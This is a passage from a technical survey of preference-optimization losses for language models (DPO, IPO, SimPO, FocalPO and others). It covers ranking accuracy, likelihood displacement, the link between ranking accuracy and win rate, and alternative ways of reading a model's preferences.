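$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

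where τ is a setting. The loss is zero when m = 1/(2τ) − c. With τ = 0.1, the target is a movement of 5 nats, so the worked pair would end at −15, and moving it any further would increase the loss. Chen and colleagues prove that zero loss guarantees a wrong ranking whenever c exceeds 1/(2τ). With τ = 0.01, the target is 50 nats and the worked pair would end at +30, but a pair with c = 423.4 would still be wrong.

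They suggest that the margin could depend on c. For example, a margin of c + 5 would bring every pair to m = 5, but c would then cancel from the loss, which would no longer depend on the reference model. IPO also did not lead to better output than DPO in experiments by Meng and colleagues. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 3 to 7 points lower in all four training set-ups.

### Losses on the likelihood itself

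SLiC-HF, RRHF and SimPO apply the ranking loss to the model's own likelihoods. SLiC-HF compares totals, while RRHF and SimPO compare averages per token. SimPO's loss includes a margin γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The model ranks a pair correctly by average when this loss is at most log(1 + e^γ), or 1.313 for γ = 1. This threshold does not contain c, so it is the same for every pair.

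SimPO also pushes harder on wrong rankings from the start. Suppose that the preferred response averages −1.8 nats per token and the dispreferred one −1.5, with β = 2 and γ = 1. The initial loss is 1.78 and the gradient weight is 0.83. When the two averages become equal, the weight is still 0.73, so the push continues past the point where the ranking flips. (Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5.)

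Results support this approach when the score is the average log-probability per token. RRHF raised Alpaca's accuracy on HH-RLHF from 45% to 62%, a far larger gain than the DPO models in Chen and colleagues' survey made. SimPO produced a positive margin between preferred and dispreferred responses regardless of their difference in length. Without length normalisation, the margin was negative when the preferred response was shorter.

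Higher accuracy did not always mean better writing. When Meng and colleagues raised SimPO's margin, accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. Larger margins also lowered the average log-likelihood of preferred responses.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, explain what dropping the reference model does to the optimum. They replace the penalty for leaving the reference model with a bonus for entropy, meaning for spreading probability over many responses. The optimal model is then

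$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, e^{r(x,y)/\alpha_H}$$

where α_H controls the size of the bonus. A response with a higher reward is now always more probable, so under the Bradley-Terry model the idealized ranking accuracy is 100%. SimPO follows from this objective after two practical changes, length normalisation and the margin, which the derivation itself does not supply.

A model at this optimum would be useless as a chatbot because gibberish strings are so numerous that together they would get nearly all the probability, as happens when length-normalised likelihoods are rescaled to sum to 1. The reference model prevents this by giving gibberish almost no probability. SimPO avoids it because training starts from a fluent model, compares only responses in the dataset and ends after a limited number of small steps.

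Çağatan and Akgün tested the same objective in online training, where the model generates new responses and a reward model scores them. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate of 10^−6, all three over-optimised, meaning their reward rose while their summaries got worse. The usual penalty for diverging from the reference model kept training stable at that rate. Lower rates helped the smallest and largest models, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still did no better than its SFT version. They ran each setting only once, so the differences between sizes may be due to chance. The results suggest that removing the reference model is safer with a fixed dataset than with online training.

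### Giving wrong rankings more or less weight

Another approach changes how much each pair contributes to training, and two papers recommend opposite changes. Liu, Yu and colleagues propose FocalPO, which reduces the weight of wrongly ranked pairs. Let p be the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the rater's choice. DPO's loss is −log p, and FocalPO multiplies it by p^0.05. This lowers the gradient weight from 0.99 to 0.61 for a pair with p = 0.01, but only from 0.50 to 0.47 for a pair with p = 0.5.

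FocalPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 54.7% with Llama 3 8B, compared with 48.2% for DPO and 53.7% for SimPO. With Mistral 7B, FocalPO scored 22.5%, DPO 20.6% and SimPO 21.5%. The benchmark has 805 questions, so FocalPO's one-point leads over SimPO could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also tried the reverse, multiplying the loss by 1 − p to emphasise wrongly ranked pairs, but this performed worse than DPO. The comparison is uneven because this factor changes the weights much more than p^0.05 does. At p = 0.9, it removes 90% of the loss.

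In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) argue that training should put more weight on wrongly ranked pairs. They rewrite DPO as a loss on the model's own log-ratio with a margin of −βc. If the reference model ranks a pair wrongly, the margin is negative, so the gradient becomes small while the model's ranking is still wrong. If the reference model ranks it correctly, the margin is positive, and DPO keeps widening the gap on pairs that need no correction. Their method, AMaPO, modifies SimPO by giving each pair its own margin, which is large for wrongly ranked pairs and zero for correctly ranked ones. They report higher ranking accuracy and better benchmark results than earlier methods.

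Deng and colleagues define ranking accuracy by total likelihood but train on averages, and they treat the two as equivalent for most methods. The two scores can disagree when the responses differ in length, as in the worked pair, so improving one may not improve the other.

The two papers may both be right, because they mean different pairs by "wrongly ranked". *FocalPO* means pairs whose implicit reward is wrong, so training has moved them against their labels. Many of these pairs probably have bad labels, like the one about the piano, so giving them less weight makes sense. *AMaPO* means pairs whose preferred response has the lower average likelihood, which may be only because the reference model started that way. Giving these pairs more weight may help if their labels are sound, but neither paper's rule distinguishes bad labels from hard pairs.

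### New responses and a new reference model

Chen and colleagues recommend stronger reference models and iterative training, in which developers update the reference model or collect new pairs between rounds. If 75% of raters prefer the first response in the worked pair, the formula for the optimum shows that one perfect round at β = 0.1 raises the log-ratio from −20 to −9.0. A second round on the same preferences, with the trained model as the new reference, raises it to +2.0. A single round at β = 0.05 would give the same result, so updating the reference model has the same effect as loosening the original constraint.

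New pairs can also help because they let raters or a reward model judge text that the model is likely to write. Meng and colleagues generated five responses per prompt with the starting model and had a ranking model choose the best and worst. DPO on these pairs raised the length-controlled win rate by 9.7 points for Mistral 7B and 14.3 points for Llama 3 8B, compared with 6.7 and 12.0 points on existing UltraFeedback pairs. The two setups also used different starting models and judges, so the new responses may not be the cause of the larger gains. Two samples from one model can still differ greatly in length, so new pairs do not ensure a small c.

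### Variants from 2026

Several recent methods keep some of the reference model's influence or make the margin easier to set. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* proposes a hybrid loss that should prevent premature satisfaction while keeping DPO's stability. The simplest version of this idea would set c to zero in the loss whenever the reference model ranks a pair wrongly. The loss on that pair would then start above 0.693, and the model would rank the pair correctly once the loss fell below that value. The other pairs would train as in ordinary DPO.

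*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines why SimPO is difficult to tune. Raising β from 5 to 10 roughly doubles the gradient on a pair whose preferred response is behind by 0.5 nats per token, but cuts it by more than 80% on a pair whose preferred response leads by the same amount. A large β thus concentrates training on wrong rankings, and whether this helps depends on the dataset. Results are also sensitive to the margin, γ. On pairs with small gaps, lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised Pythia-2.8B's win rate from 3% to 49%.

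Their alternative divides the difference between the two average log-likelihoods by the absolute value of their sum, giving a number between −1 and 1. For the worked pair, this is 0.5/3.5 = 0.14. Training pushes this number toward a target ξ, which developers choose from the number's distribution before training, for example the value that only 5 to 10% of pairs already exceed. A pair that reaches a positive target is ranked correctly by average log-likelihood. Fan and colleagues report better benchmark results than with earlier methods, and in their training curves the preferred responses became more probable and the dispreferred ones less probable.

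*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to DPO and SimPO meant to stop preferred responses from losing likelihood during training. The penalty increases as the sum of the two length-normalised likelihoods in a pair moves away from its value under the reference model. With SimPO on UltraFeedback, the penalty left the likelihood of preferred responses about the same and lowered that of dispreferred responses much further, widening the gap between them.

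DPO changed most tokens' log-probabilities in Llama 3.1 8B by less than 2.5 nats, but the largest drop within a response was typically about 10 nats. In the worked pair, one such drop in the preferred response would more than cancel the 6 nats that DPO had gained.

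## What a correct ranking says about what the model writes

Ranking accuracy depends only on which of two likelihoods is higher, so it can rise while both likelihoods fall. In the worked pair, the reference model gives the preferred response a log-likelihood of −120 and the dispreferred one −100. If training moves these to −140 and −145, the ranking and the order of the implicit rewards are both correct, but the model is about 485 million times less likely to write the preferred response than before training.

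The probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1, so if the preferred and dispreferred responses together lose probability, other responses must gain it. A preference pair contains no information about what those other responses are.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement. By their definition, it occurs when training lowers both the loss on a preference dataset and the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses. The loss can still fall because the log-likelihood of the dispreferred responses typically drops even more.

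An example with three possible responses shows what comparing only two of them leaves out. The starting probabilities come from Im and colleagues, and the two outcomes are invented.

| Response | Before training | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Dispreferred | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Outside the pair | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

In both outcomes, the preferred response is twice as probable as the dispreferred one. The ranking has gone from wrong to right, and the DPO loss at β = 1 has fallen from 0.693 to 0.318. But the model writes the preferred response less often than before in outcome 1 and more often in outcome 2. Im and colleagues trace the problem to the normalising constant Z(x), which cancels from the DPO loss. Without it, the loss does not hold the pair's total probability steady.

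Outcome 1 can be good or bad, depending on the third response. If the third response is a paraphrase of the preferred one, the chance of a good answer has risen from 60% to 90%. Razin and colleagues call this benign displacement. If the third response is harmful, the model now gives a harmful answer 70% of the time instead of 30%. They call displacement catastrophic when the probability moves to responses substantially worse than the preferred one, such as those with the opposite meaning.

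### Training on a single token

Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to the number of training pairs or tokens, or to the supervised fine-tuning before preference training. Razin and colleagues produced it in a setting with almost none of these complications. They had a model answer with one token whether it agreed with a statement. After a round of fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table shows the average probability of the preferred token before training and at its lowest point during training.

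| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", another form of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
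| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "No", "Never", "Maybe", other forms of "sure" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability mostly went to variants of the preferred token, such as the same word with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, much of it went to tokens with the opposite meaning. The same thing happened without the initial fine-tuning and with IPO in place of DPO.

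Ranking accuracy would not have shown the failure in OLMo-1B, which switched from "No" to "Yes" during DPO. "No" started at an average probability of 0.85, so the model must have ranked it above "Never" on most prompts before training. DPO then widened the ratio between them, so the ranking would have stayed correct.

### Why similar responses fall together

Each token's logit is the product of the hidden representation, h, and the token's own row in the model's output matrix, called its unembedding, W. Training on a pair of single tokens moves h in the direction W(y_w) − W(y_l). Razin and colleagues prove that the log-probability of any other token z then changes at a rate proportional to

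$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

plus a term that is the same for all such tokens. A token outside the pair therefore gains most if its unembedding points from the dispreferred token towards the preferred one.

In this invented example, each unembedding has two numbers. The first runs from disagreement (negative) to agreement (positive), and the second measures emphasis.

| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
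|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | (−2, 0) | −1 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| "Never" | (−3, 1) | −2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| "Yes" | (2, 0) | +1 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

The direction from "Never" to "No" is (1, −1), which points partly towards agreement because "Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No". A step of size 0.5 in that direction raises the logit of "Yes" and lowers the logits of "No" and "Never". This makes "No" about 22 times as probable as "Never", up from 8 times, and "Yes" almost as probable as "No".

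For responses of several tokens, displacement also depends on the hidden representations along the way. Razin and colleagues turned this result into a score for each pair, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let H_w be the sum of the hidden representations from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the dispreferred response. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

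If H_w = (3, 1) and H_l = (4, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If H_l = (1, 3), it is 6 − 10 = −4. A higher score means that the model's internal representations of the two responses are more similar and that displacement should be worse. Computing the scores takes one pass over the dataset and no training.

For simplicity, the derivation treats the hidden representations as numbers that training can adjust directly, and it assumes very small training steps. It also has coefficients that depend on the model's token probabilities, which the score replaces with 1 because most of them turned out to be positive.

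The score nevertheless predicted displacement well in practice. Razin and colleagues sorted the UltraFeedback pairs by CHES, took a group of 512 pairs at each of five points from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a separate model on each group. Preferred responses lost more likelihood in groups with higher scores, and gained likelihood in the lowest-scoring groups. Two simpler measures of similarity did not predict displacement. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, which an earlier paper had proposed as an indicator.

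CHES partly reflects length. On UltraFeedback, over 99% of the products between Llama 3 8B's hidden representations were positive, so a longer dispreferred response adds more positive terms and raises the score. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalised version to select training data.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

In their most serious example, they tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. Both models already refused many. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals. A judge model classified the responses, and refusals were marked as preferred. If both responses were of the same type, a reward model chose the preferred one.

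DPO on these pairs made both models refuse less often. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The tradeoff between safety and helpfulness that is common in safety training can't explain the drop, because the preferred responses in the training data were all refusals.

In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. These pairs resemble "No" over "Never" because training that made one refusal less likely also made the other less likely, and probability moved to answers that complied. When the researchers trained only on these pairs, or only on pairs of two compliant answers, refusal rates fell about as much as they had with the full dataset.

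Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again beyond that, so the method had to discard at least 85% of the data.

The models had written these responses themselves, so using pairs from a model's own output does not prevent displacement. If anything, a model that already behaves consistently is likely to produce two responses of the same type.

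### Later work on causes and remedies

In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found displacement on held-out UltraFeedback pairs as well as in training. They point out that some pairs in this dataset are nearly identical. In one, both responses state that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the preferred one adds that he is the protagonist. To measure how often raising the preferred response conflicts with lowering the dispreferred one, they compared the gradients of the two log-likelihoods under a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. For 71.4% of the pairs, the gradients pointed in broadly the same direction, so a small step that lowers the likelihood of the dispreferred response also tends to lower that of the preferred one.

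To help preferred responses keep their likelihood during DPO training, one method multiplies the implicit reward of the dispreferred response by a number slightly below 1, which weakens the pressure to make that response less likely. Preferred responses kept more of their likelihood, but reward accuracy fell slightly. The resulting models still did better than DPO in the researchers' win-rate comparison, so output can improve while reward accuracy declines.

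Displacement can also come from other pairs in the dataset. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), updating on one pair raised the likelihood of a response similar in meaning to the preferred one, but updates on many pairs interfered with each other, which the paper suggests as a cause of displacement. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites an earlier analysis of DPO's gradient, which found that DPO tends to prioritise lowering the likelihood of the dispreferred response and that its results depend strongly on the fine-tuned model it starts from.

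Im and colleagues traced much of the lost likelihood to a few tokens per response. They explain that these tokens' probabilities change so much because the gradient of a token's log-probability is the gradient of its probability divided by that probability, so very improbable tokens can dominate an update. This may also explain how DPO can improve a model's writing while lowering the likelihood of preferred responses. If most of the drop in likelihood comes from a handful of tokens that the model would rarely have chosen, the rest of its behaviour may hardly get worse.

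Displacement should do more damage when few responses are acceptable. A chat question has many good answers, so the lost probability may well move to another good answer, but nearly every alternative to a correct solution of a mathematics problem is wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this connection and cites several papers in which DPO reduced performance on mathematics and reasoning.

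Another line of work changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The usual KL penalty belongs to a family called f-divergences, each of which applies a function f to the ratio t of a response's probability under the tuned model to its probability under the reference model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proves that a penalty can resist displacement only if f has its minimum at t = 1 or above, but does not prove that this condition is sufficient. The KL penalty, f(t) = t log t, fails the condition because its minimum is at t ≈ 0.37. The paper's alternative loss, SquaredPO, reduced displacement and was competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks, though most of the tests used one model and one dataset.

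Researchers also disagree about whether to discard difficult pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) argues for keeping them and using a curriculum that treats pairs according to their difficulty. With Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, its method outperformed two losses that add a term to keep preferred responses likely. Filtering by CHES discards so much data that a method that learns from difficult pairs would be an advantage, if it also prevents failures like the one in refusal training.

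### Recognising a correct answer without being able to write one

Even without displacement, a model can rank every pair correctly and almost never write a good response. Consider the task of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a graph that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Ten points can be listed in 3,628,800 orders. If the graph has a single such cycle, 20 of these orders describe it, since the route can start at any of the ten points and run in either direction. Suppose a model always writes one of the 3,628,800 orders, and each valid order is twice as probable as each invalid one. Its ranking accuracy is 100%, but it writes a valid route only about once in 91,000 attempts.

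Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this in their 2025 paper on implicit reward models. An implicit reward model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ even if training has raised the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). In the example with ten points, if the reference model treats all orders as equally likely, a margin of 0.5 at β = 0.1 is possible with an increase of at most about 148 times. Even with the full increase, the model would write a valid route only about once in 1,200 attempts.

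They tested this with Pythia-1B. Each prompt described a graph with at least one Hamiltonian cycle, the preferred response was a valid cycle, and the dispreferred response was an ordering of the same points that did not form one. The implicit reward ranked all the training pairs and 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, while an explicit reward model ranked 98.0% of the test pairs correctly. When they had the same models generate cycles for the training and test graphs, none was valid. These results are averages over three training runs.

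The 99.3% is a reward accuracy, which could differ from ranking accuracy, but the two are probably close in this task. Both responses list the same points, so they have nearly the same length, and a reference model that can't solve the task should assign them similar likelihoods.

This experiment is an extreme case because finding Hamiltonian cycles is believed to be much harder than checking them. Most chat models can already write a reasonable answer to an ordinary question, and training only has to make the better answers more common.

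### Ranking accuracy and win rate during DPO

Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate, using Pythia-2.8B and the HH-RLHF dataset. At several checkpoints during one pass of DPO, they measured ranking accuracy and had the model answer prompts from the training set. AlpacaEval's automatic judge, which uses GPT-4, compared 500 of these answers with a baseline. The researchers also recorded how far the model's weights had moved from their starting values.

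Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still falling at that point, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the change.

A second experiment varied the influence of the reference model. Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference log-ratio c in the DPO loss by a number γ:

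$$\mathcal{L}^{\gamma} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} + \gamma c\right)\right)$$

With γ = 1 this is ordinary DPO. With γ = 0 the reference model drops out of the loss, and training directly compares the model's own likelihoods. For the worked pair (c = 20, β = 0.1), the initial gradient weight is 0.88 at γ = 0, 0.50 at γ = 1 and 0.12 at γ = 2. A small γ thus concentrates training on pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly, and a large γ on pairs it already ranks correctly.

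They trained models with nine values of γ from 0 to 2, for five passes over the data, and evaluated the best model for each value. Ranking accuracy and win rate again moved together for models whose weights had stayed near their starting values, and in opposite directions for models whose weights had moved further. The two measures moved together more closely when γ was larger.

Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the likelihoods in a pair too far apart damages the writing ability the model acquired in its original training. The results fit that explanation but do not test it directly. In the first experiment, the distance from the starting weights grows with training time, so either could have caused the win rate to fall. The second experiment separates the two better because γ changes how far the model moves. Both experiments use one model and one dataset, and a win rate from 500 answers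 has a standard error of about 2.2 points. But Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern with different models when they raised SimPO's margin, as accuracy kept improving after the win rate had begun to fall.

### Models that classify well and models that write well

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) found an even sharper split in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained the same kind of model with the same loss, IPO, both offline and online. Offline training used a fixed set of preference pairs. In online training, the model kept writing new pairs, and a preference model trained on the fixed set chose the better response in each.

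An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model replaced human raters. It both labelled the fixed dataset and determined the final win rates, so a mismatch between rater and judge can't explain the results. The tuned models had 770 million parameters. The tasks were summarisation, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and Chatbot Arena conversations.

Offline models ranked 60 to 70% of the pairs in the fixed dataset correctly. Online models stayed slightly below 50%, but they wrote better responses. Even among offline models, accuracy had little correlation with win rate. Tang and colleagues measured accuracy relative to the fine-tuned starting model, so this is again reward accuracy. Each estimate used 256 pairs and had a standard error of about 3 points, so the online models' accuracy may have been no different from chance.

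Likelihood displacement appeared in all of these experiments and was strongest in the offline models. Tang and colleagues observe that offline training often reaches high accuracy by making preferred responses unlikely and dispreferred ones even less likely. Online training uses responses the model currently tends to write, so it shifts probability among them directly. Online models never have to learn a fixed set of pairs, which may be why they did not become good at classifying such pairs.

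They also tried to give offline training the advantages of online training. They saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new model on them. This closed little of the gap, except on Chatbot Arena. Pairs written entirely by a model with a high win rate did not help much either. Having the fine-tuned starting model write at least one response in each pair did help. Whether the model in training would plausibly write the responses therefore seems to matter more than how good they are.

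None of the models ranked pairs of its own responses significantly better than chance. They were presumably far from the theoretical optimum, at which a model's implicit reward would rank every such pair correctly. A good score on a fixed dataset therefore may not carry over to the model's own responses.

### When accuracy and win rate agree

The experiments by Im and colleagues look more favourable to accuracy. They trained several models on UltraFeedback with six methods, then measured reward accuracy on held-out pairs and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. "Penalty" is their own addition, which keeps the total length-normalised likelihood of a pair steady. DPOP and DPO with fine-tuning add terms that make the preferred response more likely.

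| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B, win rate | OLMo 7B, accuracy | OLMo 7B, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 76.2% | 26.7% | 60.2% | 5.2% |
| SimPO with penalty | 75.8% | 25.5% | 65.1% | 8.7% |
| DPO with penalty | 77.2% | 25.0% | 73.3% | 9.9% |
| DPO | 74.7% | 21.7% | 71.1% | 9.0% |
| DPOP | 61.9% | 15.9% | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| DPO with fine-tuning | 37.7% | 4.1% | 59.1% | 2.7% |

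For both Llama and OLMo, the rank correlation between accuracy and win rate across the six methods is 0.83. Much of this correlation comes from the methods that performed very badly. DPO with fine-tuning had the lowest accuracy and left both models with lower win rates than they had before training (18.8% for Llama and 4.5% for OLMo). Among the four best methods for Llama, accuracy varies by only 2.5 points, and SimPO has the highest win rate but not the highest accuracy. Reward accuracy can therefore reveal a failed training run, but it is a poor guide to which of two reasonably successful models writes better.

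Protecting the likelihood of preferred responses is also not enough to improve the writing. The methods in the last two rows were designed to protect it, but both produced worse writing than ordinary DPO on both models.

### Probability and quality in a model's own responses

The studies so far mostly score responses from a dataset. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) instead examines how the quality of the responses a tuned model writes relates to their likelihood under the model before preference training.

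Their result follows from the formula for the RLHF optimum. Taking its logarithm gives

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

If we sample a large batch of responses to one prompt from the tuned model, a standard result in information theory says that their average log-likelihood under that model will almost certainly be close to the negative of the model's entropy. The left side of the equation is therefore roughly constant from batch to batch, and so is the sum of the first two terms on the right, the reference model's log-likelihood and the reward divided by β. A batch with a higher average reward must then have a lower average log-likelihood under the reference model. At β = 0.1, if the average reward is 0.5 higher, that log-likelihood will be about 5 nats lower.

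Tan and colleagues confirmed the trade-off in small artificial models and in publicly available models trained with RLHF. They measured quality with a reward model, whose scores may not always match human judgement. The trade-off applies to averages over batches, and they note that individual responses can show a different relationship, an example of Simpson's paradox.

The tuned model's own average log-likelihood hardly varies between large batches, so it can't be used to tell which batch has the better responses. The model can still have a high ranking accuracy on pairs, because individual responses can differ a great deal in likelihood.

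Even for models without preference training, more probable text is not always better. Tan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which quality rose with probability up to around the average log-probability of human writing, then fell. So if both responses in a pair are already more predictable than typical human text, the more likely one may be duller.

Output quality also depends on sampling settings. Nucleus sampling, for example, draws each token only from the most probable candidates. Tan and colleagues show that such settings move a model along the trade-off between reward and reference likelihood. They change the responses but not the ranking accuracy calculated from the unmodified probabilities.

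### Conditions for predicting output quality

A correct ranking guarantees that the model will often write the preferred response only if the two responses together hold much of the probability. If their total probability is M, the preferred response must have at least M/2. For a yes-or-no question where "Yes" and "No" together have a probability of 0.95, a correct ranking means the model gives the preferred answer at least 47.5% of the time. For two long chat replies with a total probability of 10^−40, the guarantee is of no practical use because the model will almost never write either one.

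For long replies, ranking accuracy can predict quality only if whatever changes the ranking also changes the replies the model is likely to write. Chen and colleagues' results suggest this holds early in preference training, while the model is still close to its reference model. It should hold better for pairs that resemble the model's own output, and Tang and colleagues' experiments support this for training data. The pairs also need to differ in the quality of interest. If most pairs consist of two refusals, the test mainly measures whether the model ranks the better refusal higher, and a model could score well even after it had stopped refusing.

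Recording the average likelihood of the preferred responses during training takes almost no extra work, since DPO already computes it. A sharp fall is a reason to look at what the model now writes, though DPO models often improve even when this likelihood falls sharply. For behaviour that matters, such as refusing dangerous requests, developers need to generate answers and count how many show the behaviour.

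## Comparing likelihood with other ways of reading a model's preference

A model may have low ranking accuracy because it contains no information about which response people prefer, or it may contain that information while something else, such as length, determines the order of the likelihoods. Researchers can investigate which is the case by reading the same model's preference in other ways.

| Reading | What goes in | What comes out | Main bias |
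|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | The prompt and one response | Log-probability of the whole response | Length and wording |
| Direct choice | The prompt and both responses | The label of one response | Order of the responses |
| "Yes" probability | The prompt, one response and a yes-or-no question | Probability of "Yes" | Phrasing of the question |
| Linear probe | The model's hidden representations | A score for each response | Anything that happens to go with the labels in the training pairs |

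Direct choice and "Yes" probability use only what the model generates after the question, so they can also work with chat endpoints that do not score supplied text.

### Asking the model to choose

In direct choice, a researcher puts the prompt and both responses into one message, labels the responses 1 and 2, and asks the model which is better. The model can compare the responses point by point, but its choice often depends on which one comes first.

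Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, tested whether models choose the same option when the order of the options is reversed. Five models compared the answer options to 1,140 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, two at a time and in both orders. GPT-4o chose the same option both times for 67.1% of pairs and Qwen1.5 110B for 82.8%, and the other three models fell in between. Random choices would have given about 50%. Some inconsistency is unsurprising because half of the pairs consist of two wrong answers. Newer models may do better.

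Averaging a model's log-odds over both orders of the two responses removes a constant order effect. Suppose the log-odds of choosing the preferred response are +1.4 when it comes first and −0.6 when it comes second. The model picks the first response both times, but the average is +0.4, which slightly favors the preferred response.

### The probability of "Yes"

Another method shows the model one response at a time and asks whether it is good. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO* (here short for implicit preference optimization, not identity preference optimization), score each response by

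$$\frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

where the two probabilities are those of "Yes" and "No" as the first token of the answer. A pair counts as correct if the preferred response has the higher score. In one example, a correct program for Fibonacci numbers scores 0.67 and a faulty one 0.35. Scores of 0.95 and 0.90 would also count as correct, so a general tendency to answer "Yes" does no harm if it affects both responses equally.

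On *RewardBench*, eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters had average accuracies of 59.9% to 78.1% when their preferences were read by likelihood. When the same models rated each response on a five-point scale, accuracy was 17.4% to 49.8%, because they often gave both responses the same rating. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini, including those from asking it to choose between the two responses directly.

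| Category | "Yes" probability | Direct choice | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 83.7% | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| Safety | 91.7% | 78.4% | 57.1% |
| Programming | 95.3% | 94.1% | 62.8% |
| Mathematics | 59.5% | 73.4% | 34.9% |
| Average | 82.6% | 80.9% | 54.4% |

"Yes" probability and direct choice have similar averages, but direct choice scores about 14 points higher on mathematics and about 14 points lower on safety. Seeing both solutions may help a model find an error in mathematics. The advantage of "Yes" probability on safety could come from its prompts, which described the response as a refusal and so may have hinted at the right answer. The direct-choice figures come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, so the phrasing of the questions also differed.

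Garg and colleagues chose their prompts by testing candidates with one small model on 50 examples from each category of the benchmark itself. These prompts did not suit every model. On one set of easy chat pairs, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 80.3% and Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 24.2%. A score that far below chance means Llama's answers tracked some difference between the responses, but in the wrong direction.

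The paper reports that instruction-tuned models consistently did better than base models, but its detailed results include exceptions, such as Llama 3 8B, whose score on the mathematics pairs fell from 77.2% to 55.0% after instruction tuning. On *RM-Bench*, the twelve base and instruction-tuned models scored between 45% and 58% on mathematics and between 49% and 57% on programming. Garg and colleagues did not measure the responses' likelihoods, so their experiments can't show which way of reading a model's preference is better.

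### Training a linear probe

A linear probe scores a response from the model's hidden representations instead of its output. A researcher runs each response through the model, records these representations, and uses labelled pairs to fit one weight for each number in them. The score is the weighted sum of those numbers. An explicit reward model computes its score the same way, but its training usually changes the network as well.

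Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, trained such a probe on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, an open model that runs each token through the same layers four times. The probe received the average representation over the last 384 tokens of each HH-RLHF conversation. After training on 32,000 pairs, it picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of 8,000 held-out pairs (95% confidence interval 60.5% to 62.6%). A small nonlinear network that scored each reply separately reached 64.9%. Always picking the longer reply was correct 51.8% of the time.

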